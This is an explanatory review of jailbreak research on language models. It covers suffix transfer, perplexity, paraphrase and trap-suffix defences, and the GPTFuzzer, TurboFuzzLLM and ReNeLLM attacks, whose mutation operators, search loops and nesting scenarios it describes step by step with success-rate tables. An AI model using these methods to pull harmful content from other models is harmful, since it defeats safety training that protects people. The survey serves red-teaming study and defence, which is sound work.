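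Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose a more general explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They suggest that a jailbreak transfers when two models represent text in similar ways. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 prompts, and each model replied ten times to each prompt. A language-model judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of its ten replies, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one of them scored 0.5 or more.

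Angell and colleagues compared two models' representations by giving both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other prompts with the closest representations. Similarity is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If every prompt's two lists shared 50 entries, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend on what the models refuse.

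They then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. It always predicted well between very similar models but only sometimes between dissimilar ones, so a model unlike the surrogate isn't necessarily safe. The relationship was stronger when both models had at least 14 billion parameters. However, these results don't measure how many attacks succeeded. A model that resisted nearly every prompt could still score highly on predictability if the few that worked were also the strongest on the other model.

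A second experiment tests more directly whether similarity between models makes attacks transfer. In each of three pairs of models, Angell and colleagues trained one, the student, to imitate the other's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training, and never used the other model's replies to harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated.

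The 33 strategies were mostly things like role-play and encodings, so those results provide little evidence about suffixes. But Angell and colleagues also used GCG to compute suffixes on each student before and after training, targeting a complete answer instead of an affirmative opening. The suffixes from the trained students again transferred better. That fits the good transfer to GPT-3.5 from Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

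The mismatched-generalisation hypothesis attributes jailbreaks to a failure of safety training to generalise. Angell and colleagues conclude that the deeper flaw lies in the models' representations, but their experiments don't clearly separate the two explanations. Two models that represent text alike and learned to refuse from similar examples would probably have the same gaps in their safety training. Imitation also changes more than the measured similarity, and transfer did not rise exactly in step with that similarity.

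Hiding a closed model's weights keeps an attacker from computing gradients, but it offers less protection if a similar open model exists or if the attacker can make one from the closed model's ordinary replies. This is an inference, since all 20 models were open. An outsider also can't measure how similar a closed model is, because the measure needs its internal representations. For these reasons, Angell and colleagues favour separate classifiers, which a developer can update without retraining the model.

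*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent transfer figures, using a variant of GCG designed for transfer. Suffixes computed on Llama 3 8B had an ASR of 20% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% on GPT-4.1 mini. Those computed on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna had an ASR of only 1% to 3%. Suffixes still transferred to closed models, but much less often than in 2023, and the Vicuna family, which had worked well as a surrogate then, was now a poor choice.

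### Perplexity filters

Whatever a suffix does inside the model, it usually looks strange from outside. Perplexity puts a number on this. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

A text has a perplexity of 10 if each of its tokens has a probability of 0.1, and a perplexity of 10,000 if each has a probability of one in 10,000. GCG picks tokens for their effect on the reply, and its loss does not favour fluent text. It therefore tends to produce sequences of tokens that almost never occur together in ordinary writing, and a language model gives each of these tokens a very low probability.

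Soon after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) turned this into a filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One version blocks a prompt if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold. The other checks ten tokens at a time and blocks the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. This can catch a strange suffix even when an ordinary request lowers the prompt's average. If the request has a log perplexity of 3 and an equally long suffix has one of 9, the whole prompt averages only 6, but windows inside the suffix still score around 9.

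For each version, Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among AdvBench's plain requests, so that none of them would trigger it. They tested suffixes computed on Vicuna and Guanaco, using five open models of about 7 billion parameters. The windowed filter caught every suffix, while the simpler filter missed 1% on one model and none on the other four.

Both filters also flagged harmless prompts, which would affect ordinary users. On harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, the simple filter wrongly flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, with rates of up to 16% depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for the filter to block prompts outright, and suggested using it to decide which prompts should get further checks.

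They also tried adding a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss, but the search mostly failed to find suffixes that were both fluent and effective. This surprised them, because attacks on image classifiers usually overcome such defences quickly. An attacker can adjust thousands of values in an image but only 20 tokens in a GCG suffix. They warned that better text optimisers might change the result.

A filter of this kind catches strange text, but a jailbreak can be written in ordinary language. In Du and colleagues' comparisons, a perplexity filter cut GCG's ASR on Vicuna 13B from 71% to 9%. Against AutoDAN, the earlier genetic algorithm, which produces readable prompts, the ASR stayed at 49%, and it didn't change on the other two models either. Perplexity filtering therefore works against the original form of GCG, but an attacker can switch to another method.

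### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Two other defences that Jain and colleagues tested alter the prompt instead of blocking it. In the first, another model paraphrases the prompt before the target sees it. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the request and loses the exact tokens of the suffix. With GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, the ASR in per cent was:

| Model | Request alone | Request and suffix | Paraphrased request and suffix |
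|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it could not make a model safer than its own training had. Alpaca answered almost everything anyway, and its small improvement came from GPT-3.5 refusing to paraphrase some requests. Paraphrasing also worsened answers to harmless prompts by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can defeat the defence in principle, but expected this to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret.

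Retokenisation splits the same text into different tokens, for example "bak" and "ing" where the model would normally use the single token "baking". GCG optimises its suffix as a particular sequence of tokens, so a different split may stop the suffix from working. At the best setting, the ASR fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but it didn't fall on Falcon, the third model.

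The split also affected the request itself. Without any suffix, Vicuna complied with 11% of harmful requests, up from 6%. Jain and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to refuse only requests split in the normal way, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation. They suggested including unusual splits in training.

These tests used small models from 2023, some of which had little safety training. They still show how fragile a GCG suffix is when its tokens change.

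### Snare, a defence that misleads the search

Filters and paraphrasers deal with a suffix once it arrives, whereas Snare, which the first version of the paper also calls TrapSuffix, is meant to interfere with the search that produces it. Du and colleagues pick 100 trap suffixes made of tokens that are rare in ordinary text. To steer an attacker's optimiser towards them, they fine-tune the model so that the attacker's loss is lower around the traps and the gradients tilt towards their tokens. The fine-tuning also trains the model to answer a prompt containing a trap with something harmless that isn't phrased as a refusal, so that an attack with a keyword judge stops early and wrongly reports a success.

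The search should then settle on either a suffix that doesn't work or one that contains trap tokens, which a simple count can detect. Snare deliberately exploits the fact that a low loss doesn't guarantee compliance. In the tests, GCG's loss fell further relative to its starting value on the defended models than on the undefended ones, but attacks on the defended models rarely succeeded.

Du and colleagues tested five attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, with 100 harmful requests per model. Probe is a faster variant of GCG, Transfer is the variant designed for transfer, and JSAA searches for suffixes by simulated annealing, a form of random search. The table adds up the results for the three models, so each count is out of 300:

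| Attack | Successes, no defence | Successes, perplexity filter | Successes, Snare | Of these, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Probe | 91 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 139 | 139 | 4 | 3 |
| Transfer | 208 | 115 | 91 | 91 |
| JSAA | 256 | 256 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 800 | 544 | 124 | 109 |

Du and colleagues report that ASR fell from 53% to 1%, but they count a jailbreak as defended if its suffix contains enough trap tokens to trace. The model actually gave harmful answers in 124 of 1,500 cases (8.3%), which is still a large improvement. A traced jailbreak can do harm if the developer checks for traps only after sending the reply. The paper's conclusion also gives the remaining ASR as "below 0.01%", apparently a misreading of a table entry of 0.01, which means 1%.

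Tracing may flag ordinary users' prompts. Du and colleagues propose setting the threshold from the scores of ordinary text, for example at the 80th percentile, which by itself would allow up to a fifth of ordinary prompts to be flagged. The "false positive rate" they report is how often an attacker wrongly believes that an attack has worked, not how often ordinary prompts are flagged. For AutoDAN, this rate was 96% to 100% on the defended models.

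Snare adds about 16 megabytes to the model and almost no delay, while the guard models that did equally well, such as WildGuard, needed 15 to 29 gigabytes and took 2 to 12 seconds. Snare also lowered MMLU scores, by 0.7 points on Llama and 1.5 on Qwen, but by 4.2 on Vicuna.

The tests against informed attackers provide limited evidence that the defence works. GCG never succeeded against the defended Qwen model, even when the attacker knew and avoided every trap or ran the search for 4,000 steps. However, Du and colleagues tested the attacker who knew the traps on only 25 requests. In another test of that size, GCG succeeded on only 16% of requests when there was no defence, so the comparison is between about four successes and none. Du and colleagues also limit their claims to attacks that search for a suffix step by step, and exclude attacks that work only through the meaning of a prompt.

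## How GPTFuzzer mutates jailbreak templates

Unlike GCG, GPTFuzzer doesn't need the target model's gradients, only its replies. It has a language model rework jailbreak templates written by people and keeps the versions that succeed. Yu and colleagues based it on fuzzing, which tests software by giving a program many unexpected inputs and watching for crashes. The term goes back to Barton Miller's 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, in which his team crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities they tested.

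Miller's team used random inputs. Many later fuzzers start from valid inputs, called seeds, and change them. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which inspired GPTFuzzer, also tracks which parts of the program each input reaches. If an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it for further mutation even if nothing crashed.

### A fuzzer for prompts

Each part of a fuzzer like AFL has a counterpart in GPTFuzzer:

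| Part | AFL | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Valid input files | 77 human-written templates |
| Mutation | Flipping bits, moving or deleting blocks of data | Rewriting by a language model |
| Execution | Running the program | Sending a prompt to the target model |
| Feedback | Crashes and newly reached code | A judge's verdict on the reply |
| What it keeps | Inputs that reach new code | Templates that produce a jailbreak |

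*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of GPTFuzzer, explains why existing fuzzers can't be used unchanged on a chatbot. Flipping bits in a template would turn it into nonsense. A language model also doesn't crash or reveal which code an input has reached, so the only feedback is its reply.

This makes the feedback cruder than AFL's. AFL can keep an input that has made progress without causing a crash, but GPTFuzzer discards a template that fails, however close it came. The feedback is more detailed when GPTFuzzer tries each template on many questions, because the template's reward is then the share of questions on which it worked.

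One round of the search goes as follows:

1. Select a template from the pool.
2. Choose a mutation operator at random and have ChatGPT apply it.
3. Put a harmful question into the new template's slot and send the prompt to the target.
4. Have the judge decide whether the reply is a jailbreak.
5. Add the new template to the pool if it worked, and discard it otherwise.

There are five operators:

- Generate produces a template in a similar style with a different scenario.
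- Crossover blends two templates into one.
- Expand adds material at the beginning.
- Shorten condenses long sentences.
- Rephrase changes the wording of every sentence but keeps the meaning.

Expand adds text only at the beginning because ChatGPT was bad at inserting it anywhere else. When Yu and colleagues scored mutations by hand from 0 to 3, ChatGPT averaged 0.23 for insertion and GPT-4 averaged 1.96. They still chose ChatGPT, which did nearly as well as GPT-4 on the five operators and took about a third of the time. Neither model was very reliable, with even GPT-4 averaging only 1.68 for crossover, but poor mutations do little harm because the fuzzer discards the ones that don't work. ChatGPT samples its words at random, so one operator can turn the same seed into many different templates.

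The 77 seeds came from an existing collection of templates that users had shared online. Yu and colleagues left out templates that needed manual changes for each question. They condensed each multi-turn template into a single message so that each attempt would require only one query.

An update to GPT-3.5 shows why an attacker might want to mutate old templates. On the March 2023 version, an average of 51.6 of the 77 templates worked on each question. On the June version, the average was 22.4, and the ASR of seven templates had fallen by more than 90 percentage points. On both versions, each of the 100 questions had at least one template that worked. Yu and colleagues also added text to the start of a template that the update had blocked, and it worked again. OpenAI did not say what it had changed, but these results would be expected if it had trained the model to refuse specific known templates.

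### Choosing which template to mutate

The pool grows during the search, and some templates are much better than others. If GPTFuzzer always mutated the template with the best record, it might miss a better one it had hardly tried, but spreading its attempts evenly would waste many queries on poor templates. This is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines without knowing how often each pays out.

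A standard solution is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which gives each seed a score:

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, N is the number of rounds completed, n is the number of times the search has selected this seed, and c sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is larger for seeds that the search has selected less often. The program selects the seed with the highest score.

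Suppose that N is 30 and c is 1. Seed A has an average reward of 0.6 from 20 uses, and seed B has an average of 0.3 from a single use:

- A scores 0.6 + √(6.80 / 21), or about 1.17.
- B scores 0.3 + √(6.80 / 2), or about 2.14.

The program selects B, although A has done twice as well, because one trial is little evidence of how good B is. If B keeps averaging 0.3 and no third seed scores higher, the program will use B eight times in a row. By then B's score has fallen to about 1.15 and A's has risen to 1.19, so the program goes back to A.

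Yu and colleagues found that UCB can still concentrate too much on the descendants of one early success. Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows promising branches of a tree and updates their scores with the results. The original templates branch from the root, and each successful mutant branches from the template it came from. To select a seed, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score, calculated with a formula like UCB's, until it reaches a template with no children.

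In an ordinary tree search of this kind, a template could never be selected again once it had a successful mutant. MCTS-Explore therefore has a probability p of stopping at each template on the way down and mutating that one. It also reduces the reward for successes deep in the tree:

adjusted reward = max(reward − α × path length, β)

The program applies this adjustment only when the reward is above zero, and credits the result to every template on the path. In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues set p to 0.1, α to 0.1 and β to 0.2. With these settings, a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.6 on a path of length three, but only 0.2 on a path of length eight. This makes the program less likely to extend long lines of descent, while the minimum of 0.2 keeps the reward for any success above zero.

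### How accurate the judge is

A fuzzer makes tens of thousands of queries, so it needs a judge that is both fast and accurate. To train one, Yu and colleagues combined the 77 templates with 100 questions, sent all 7,700 prompts to ChatGPT, and labelled the replies by hand. This took four researchers about three days, and they voted on the difficult cases. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the replies to 80 of the questions and tested it on the 1,540 replies to the other 20. The table compares it with four other judges on those replies:

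| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks it found | Refusals it miscounted as jailbreaks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rules | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | Under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 27 min |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 s |

Accuracy makes the rules look better than they were. About 35% of the replies were jailbreaks, calculating from the other figures, so a judge that called every reply a refusal would have been about 65% accurate. The rules missed two-thirds of the jailbreaks, probably in part because they treat words such as "illegal" as signs of refusal, when a model may use them in a warning added to forbidden instructions. The moderation service missed even more. Yu and colleagues point out that a step in a criminal plan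 may contain no toxic words.

RoBERTa scored 96% on replies that came from the same model and templates as its training data. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested it in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, on about 600 replies from many models and attacks. It agreed with human labels 75% of the time, compared with 88% for a GPT-4 judge and 93% for the benchmark's own classifier. Its accuracy was 35% when a reply was harmful but answered a different request. The classifier is given only the reply, not the question, so it cannot detect the mismatch.

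But HarmBench's classifier also did best on its makers' own data. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found that it agreed with their human labels 78% of the time, compared with 56% for a rule-based judge. The choice of judge can even reverse a comparison between models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), human labellers found that GCG attacks succeeded about equally often against Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). HarmBench's classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation service put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, mostly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals as harmful.

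The judge's mistakes also affect GPTFuzzer's search, because a template stays in the pool if it appears to work on even one question. If the 2.7% of refusals that RoBERTa misjudges were spread at random, a useless template tried on 100 questions would have about a 94% chance of at least one apparent success. The real chance is probably lower, since a plain refusal should be easy to recognise. With the 2024 settings, MCTS-Explore also raises any reward above zero to at least 0.2, so a template with a single apparent success in 100 earns 0.2 instead of 0.01.

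### Results against Llama 2

Yu and colleagues first measured how well the 77 original templates worked without mutation. Top-1 ASR is the success rate of the best single template. Top-5 ASR is the share of questions on which at least one of the best five templates works.

| Target | Questions on which any template worked | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR | Templates that never worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
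| Vicuna-7B | 100 of 100 | 99% | 100% | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 100 of 100 | 99% | 100% | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54 of 100 | 20% | 47% | 47 |

Vicuna and ChatGPT left little room for improvement, so the main tests used Llama 2. In one, GPTFuzzer attacked each of the 46 questions on which every human-written template had failed. It had up to 500 queries per question and stopped at the first success. In another, it had 50,000 queries to find templates that would work on all 100 questions. Testing each new template took 100 queries, so the search could try about 500 templates.

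| Starting seeds | Solved, of 46 | Average queries per question | Top-1 ASR, 100 questions | Top-5 ASR, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The best 5 | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

GPTFuzzer solved 43 of the 46 questions when it started with all 77 templates. It solved all 46 only when it started with the five best templates, and then it needed an average of 22 queries. But Yu and colleagues had already sent Llama 2 all 7,700 combinations of template and question to find out which five were best. The average excludes those queries, which an attacker would also have to send unless someone else had published a ranking.

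GPTFuzzer also had more attempts in the comparison with human-written templates. It could try up to 500 prompts per question, whereas the earlier test used 77, with the target set to give the same answer every time. More attempts alone might have produced some successes. The results from the 47 failed templates are therefore more informative, because none of these had worked on any of the 100 questions. After mutation they worked on 21 of the 46 hard questions, and with the larger budget they led to a single template that worked on 53 of the 100. Many of them evidently contained a technique that still worked on Llama 2 when reworded.

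Yu and colleagues repeated this test on the other two models, again starting only with templates that had never worked. On ChatGPT, GPTFuzzer found a template that worked on all 100 questions. On Vicuna, its best template worked on only about 40%, although Vicuna was easier to attack in every other test. Only one of the 77 templates had failed completely on Vicuna, so the search started from a single seed.

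### Transfer to other models

To find templates that work more widely, Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on ChatGPT, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat together for 80,000 queries. GPTFuzzer kept a template only if it worked on at least one question on all three models. The researchers then tried the best five templates on 100 new questions and nine more models.

The top-5 ASR was 100% on ChatGPT, Vicuna-13B and Baichuan-13B, a Chinese open-weight model. It was about 80% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, over 90% on Claude 2, over 96% on PaLM 2 and over 60% on both GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The search had used ChatGPT, so that result doesn't show transfer to a new model. For Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Bard, the researchers had no API access and entered the prompts through the public websites.

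GPTFuzzer's templates did better than every other attack in the comparison, including GCG. On the commercial models, the best human-written templates came second, ahead of GCG. Claude 2 is the most striking case, because GCG suffixes had hardly worked on it in the tests by Zou and colleagues. Templates in ordinary prose may transfer better because they don't depend on the exact tokens that a particular surrogate model responds to.

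The Masterkey baseline helps separate the effect of rewriting from that of the search. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times, with no feedback from the target. The success rates were about the same as the original template's, and under 20% on the Llama 2 family. Rewriting seems to add little without a way to select the versions that work, although five rewrites of one template are a small sample.

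### Which parts matter

Yu and colleagues then changed one part of GPTFuzzer at a time and repeated the 100-question test on Llama 2, starting from all 77 templates:

| Version | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete GPTFuzzer | 60% | 87% |
| UCB selection | 55% | 81% |
| Random selection | 37% | 55% |
| Selecting each seed in turn | 29% | 59% |
| Crossover only | 47% | 72% |
| Expand only | 39% | 65% |
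| Generate only | 37% | 55% |
| Rephrase only | 32% | 59% |
| Shorten only | 23% | 49% |

Good seed selection made a large difference. UCB achieved most of the gain over random selection and was only five or six questions behind MCTS-Explore. The paper reports one result for each version and does not report how much results vary between runs, so the evidence that MCTS-Explore is better than UCB is weak.

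Every operator did worse alone than all five did together. This doesn't show that all five are necessary, although Yu and colleagues conclude that they are. Testing that would require removing one operator at a time, and removing Shorten might have made no difference. Alone, Shorten reached 23% and 49%, hardly better than the 20% and 47% of the unmutated templates. Crossover and Expand did best alone, and each produced about a quarter of the new templates in the full runs. Both tend to make templates longer, and Yu and colleagues suggest that safety-trained models may be more vulnerable to long templates, though they did not test this.

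They also list several weaknesses. GPTFuzzer depends on templates that people have already written, and its mutants tend to share their structure, so it rarely finds a new kind of attack. It leaves the harmful question in plain words, where a keyword filter could catch it. It also sends so many queries that a provider might notice and block the account.

### TurboFuzzLLM

Other researchers have since published fuzzing attacks, including *JBFuzz* (2025) and *PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025). In *TURBOFUZZLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services tried to improve GPTFuzzer itself, because they wanted large numbers of attack prompts for testing and strengthening models. They found that GPTFuzzer had too few kinds of mutation, kept succeeding on the same easy questions, and used too many queries on bad templates.

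TurboFuzzLLM adds five mutations to the original five. Two add fixed text based on tests by Wei and colleagues: one rules out common refusal words, and the other prompts an affirmative opening. A third adds new material after the template instead of before it. The other two use templates that have already succeeded. Transfer mutation gives the rewriting model a successful template and the original it descended from, then has the model make the same kind of change to a different template. This can carry over the effect of a series of mutations in one step. Few-shot mutation gives the model three of a template's most successful relatives as examples.

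GPTFuzzer chooses its operators at random, but TurboFuzzLLM learns which mutations suit which templates. It uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and keeps a table with one row for each original template and one column for each mutation. After each trial, it updates the entry for the mutation it used:

new value = 0.6 × old value + 0.4 × (mutant's ASR + 0.1 × highest value in the row)

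An old value of 0.20 becomes 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.53, or about 0.33, if the mutant worked on half the questions and the highest value in the row is 0.30. The program starts by choosing mutations at random and gradually relies more on the table, until only a fifth of its choices are random. It selects templates in a similar way.

The remaining changes save queries. Once a template has worked on a question, the program drops that question. It stops testing a template after consecutive failures on a tenth of the questions. Before mutating any templates, it tries the originals unchanged, which Goel and colleagues call a warm-up.

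They compared the two methods on 200 requests from HarmBench with a limit of about 4,000 queries for each model. They gave GPTFuzzer the same judge and rewriting model and let it drop questions it had already solved.

| Target | ASR, GPTFuzzer | ASR, TurboFuzzLLM | Queries per success, GPTFuzzer | Queries per success, TurboFuzzLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 98% | 73.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 100% | 60.3 | 14.4 |
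| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% | 34.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 100% | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 36% | 100% | 57.1 | 10.2 |

The limit of 4,000 queries was very tight for GPTFuzzer. It tries each template on every remaining question, so a single template uses 200 queries at first, and the limit covers only 20 templates at that rate. In the original experiments on Llama 2, it tried about 500 templates. When Goel and colleagues raised the limit to 20,000, GPTFuzzer's ASR on GPT-4o rose from 28% to 69%, while TurboFuzzLLM reached 100%. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from query efficiency, though TurboFuzzLLM did better at both limits.

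Removing parts of TurboFuzzLLM had these effects on its ASR against GPT-4o at the lower limit:

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Complete TurboFuzzLLM | 98% |
| Without the warm-up | 93% |
| Without the new selection methods | 76% |
| Without the five new mutations | 54% |
| Without early exit or the warm-up | 42% |
| Without early exit | 31% |

Removing early exit alone lowered the ASR to 31%, which makes it look like the most important change, but removing the warm-up as well raised the ASR to 42%. Without early exit, the warm-up probably used up most of the queries on original templates that didn't work. Among the new mutations, removing transfer mutation lowered the ASR the most, to 61%. Removing the mutation that rules out refusal vocabulary lowered it to 69%, so a technique that Wei and colleagues published in 2023 still helped against GPT-4o.

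The high success rates may be somewhat inflated because Goel and colleagues used HarmBench's main classifier both to guide the search and to score the results. Mazeika and colleagues explicitly forbid this and supply a separate classifier for use during a search. A search that keeps whatever the classifier accepts will also keep some results it accepted by mistake. TurboFuzzLLM may try a hard question many times, and one such mistake is enough to count the question as solved.

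Goel and colleagues also tested the templates, without further mutation, on new questions, the 100 in JailbreakBench. Depending on the model, 95% to 100% of the questions had at least one template that worked. The best single template for each model worked on 69% to 91%.

Goel and colleagues also used the attacks to train a defence, by fine-tuning Gemma 7B to give safe replies to 1,171 prompts that had worked on it. A new run of TurboFuzzLLM then succeeded on 26% of the HarmBench questions, and the old templates worked on 35% of the JailbreakBench questions, both down from 100%. However, the training prompts came from these same two sets of questions, and 971 of them were successful attacks from the JailbreakBench test itself, so the results don't show how well the model would resist attacks on other subjects. Goel and colleagues also did not report whether the model had become more likely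 to refuse harmless requests.

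## How ReNeLLM rewrites a request and nests it in a task

ReNeLLM rewords the harmful request, then places it in one of three fixed templates that present it as an ordinary task to complete. GPTFuzzer, by contrast, rewords a template and leaves the harmful question inside it unchanged. Ding and colleagues reasoned that a safety-trained model easily refuses a plainly worded request, so a successful attack has to disguise what the user wants.

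### The loop

A language model, GPT-3.5 in the experiments, does the rewriting with six functions. Three change the length, word order or style of the request. The others disturb its surface, through spelling, stray material or a mixture of languages. All six are supposed to preserve the meaning. One try goes as follows:

1. Draw a number from one to six, then that many functions in a random order.
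2. Apply them in turn, each to the output of the one before.
3. Have GPT-3.5 decide whether the rewritten request is still harmful, and abandon the try if it isn't.
4. Place the request in a randomly chosen scenario and send it to the target.
5. Have GPT-3.5 judge the reply. Stop if it is harmful, and otherwise start again from the original request.

After 20 tries the program gives up and keeps its last prompt, whether or not it worked.

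Step 3 checks that the rewritten request is still harmful, because a drastic summary may remove the part that made it so, and the target would then answer something it had no reason to refuse. The order of the functions also matters, since a later paraphrase may undo an earlier change of spelling.

The three scenarios are code completion, table filling and text continuation. Each is an unfinished document with gaps where the answer belongs. Ding and colleagues started with code completion, the kind of disguise CodeChameleon relies on entirely, and used language models to generate others. They supposed that a good scenario must be a task common in the model's training data, so that the model tends to fill the gaps. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the scenarios exploit competing objectives, while the odder rewritings probably exploit mismatched generalisation.

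### Whether this is optimisation

If no function is repeated, there are 6 ways to draw one function, 6 × 5 = 30 ordered ways to draw two, and so on up to six:

6 + 30 + 120 + 360 + 720 + 720 = 1,956

With three scenarios, that makes 5,868 combinations, compared with about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token GCG suffixes. There are somewhat more distinct prompts, because the shortening function produces five candidates and picks one at random. Twenty tries cover at most 0.3% of the combinations. A particular short sequence is also more likely to be drawn than a particular long one. On average, a given function comes up alone once in 36 draws, and a given ordering of all six once in 4,320.

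Ding and colleagues define the attack as a maximisation. It looks for the sequence of actions S that gives the highest score to the target's reply:

S* = argmax over S of Judge(Target(S(x)))

Yet Ding and colleagues also describe the process as needing no additional training or optimisation. Calling it optimisation is defensible because the judge returns only 0 or 1, so any success is a maximum and the search can stop there. Saying it needs no optimisation is also defensible, because a failed attempt has no effect on the next one. GCG compares losses and GPTFuzzer favours templates that have worked, whereas ReNeLLM returns to the original request and draws again with the same probabilities. In *EasyJailbreak*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) rebuilt eleven attacks from shared software components and classed ReNeLLM as prompt optimisation, although the component that selects its prompts is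 random. "Random search with a stopping test" would be more exact. Ding and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as an improvement.

Newer results show both how far random search can get and what it misses. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, ran ReNeLLM on 200 HarmBench requests with a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the rewriter. They compared a single try with the best of 120. In a third version, also limited to 120 tries, they adjusted the rewriter's weights after each batch of replies, starting afresh for every request. The table gives the ASR in per cent:

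| Target | One try | 120 random tries | 120 tries with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 77.0 | 86.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.0 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.0 | 86.0 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.5 | 56.0 | 70.5 |

On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all 120 tries failed for 44% of requests. That would almost never happen if every request had an 8.5% chance of success on each try, so the successes must be concentrated on the easier requests. Learning added 9 to 18 points without any extra tries, which suggests that the replies contain useful information that ReNeLLM discards. However, the learning version had an advantage because its reward included the same classifier that scored the results.

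### Results on the models of 2023

Ding and colleagues compared ReNeLLM with GCG, the earlier AutoDAN and PAIR, in which one language model keeps revising a prompt in the light of the target's replies. They used the 520 AdvBench behaviours. The table gives the ASR in per cent according to a GPT-4 judge:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
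| GCG | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| AutoDAN | 44.4 | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 33.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| ReNeLLM | 86.9 | 58.9 | 90.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| ReNeLLM, any of six prompts | 99.8 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The researchers ran the search against Claude 2, then tried the finished prompts on the other models. The 69.6% on Claude 2 therefore reflects up to 20 tries per request, while the other figures in that row measure how well those prompts transferred. The prompts worked even more often on Claude Instant and GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2.

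GCG's results on the commercial models look worse here than they need to, because Ding and colleagues computed its suffixes on Llama 2. In tests by Zou and colleagues, suffixes computed on Vicuna and Guanaco had transferred much better. The comparison on Llama 2 is fairer because GCG attacked that model directly, and ReNeLLM leads there by about 11 points.

Using six candidates per request raised the success rate above 95% on every model. This is close to the rate expected if the candidates succeeded independently, which would be 99.5% on GPT-4. Requests about physical harm made up a disproportionate share of the remaining failures. They were only 39 of the 520 requests, but calculating from the published percentages, they accounted for 7 of the 21 failures on GPT-4 and 10 of the 22 on Llama-2-7B.

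ReNeLLM took an average of 132 seconds to produce a successful prompt against Llama 2, compared with 565 for GCG and 956 for AutoDAN. These times come from only 16 requests, chosen from those on which several methods had succeeded, so they leave out the hard cases. They also include a new GCG search for every request, although GCG can find a universal suffix that is reusable across requests. Running ReNeLLM also costs money, because it calls a commercial model for every rewrite and every judgement.

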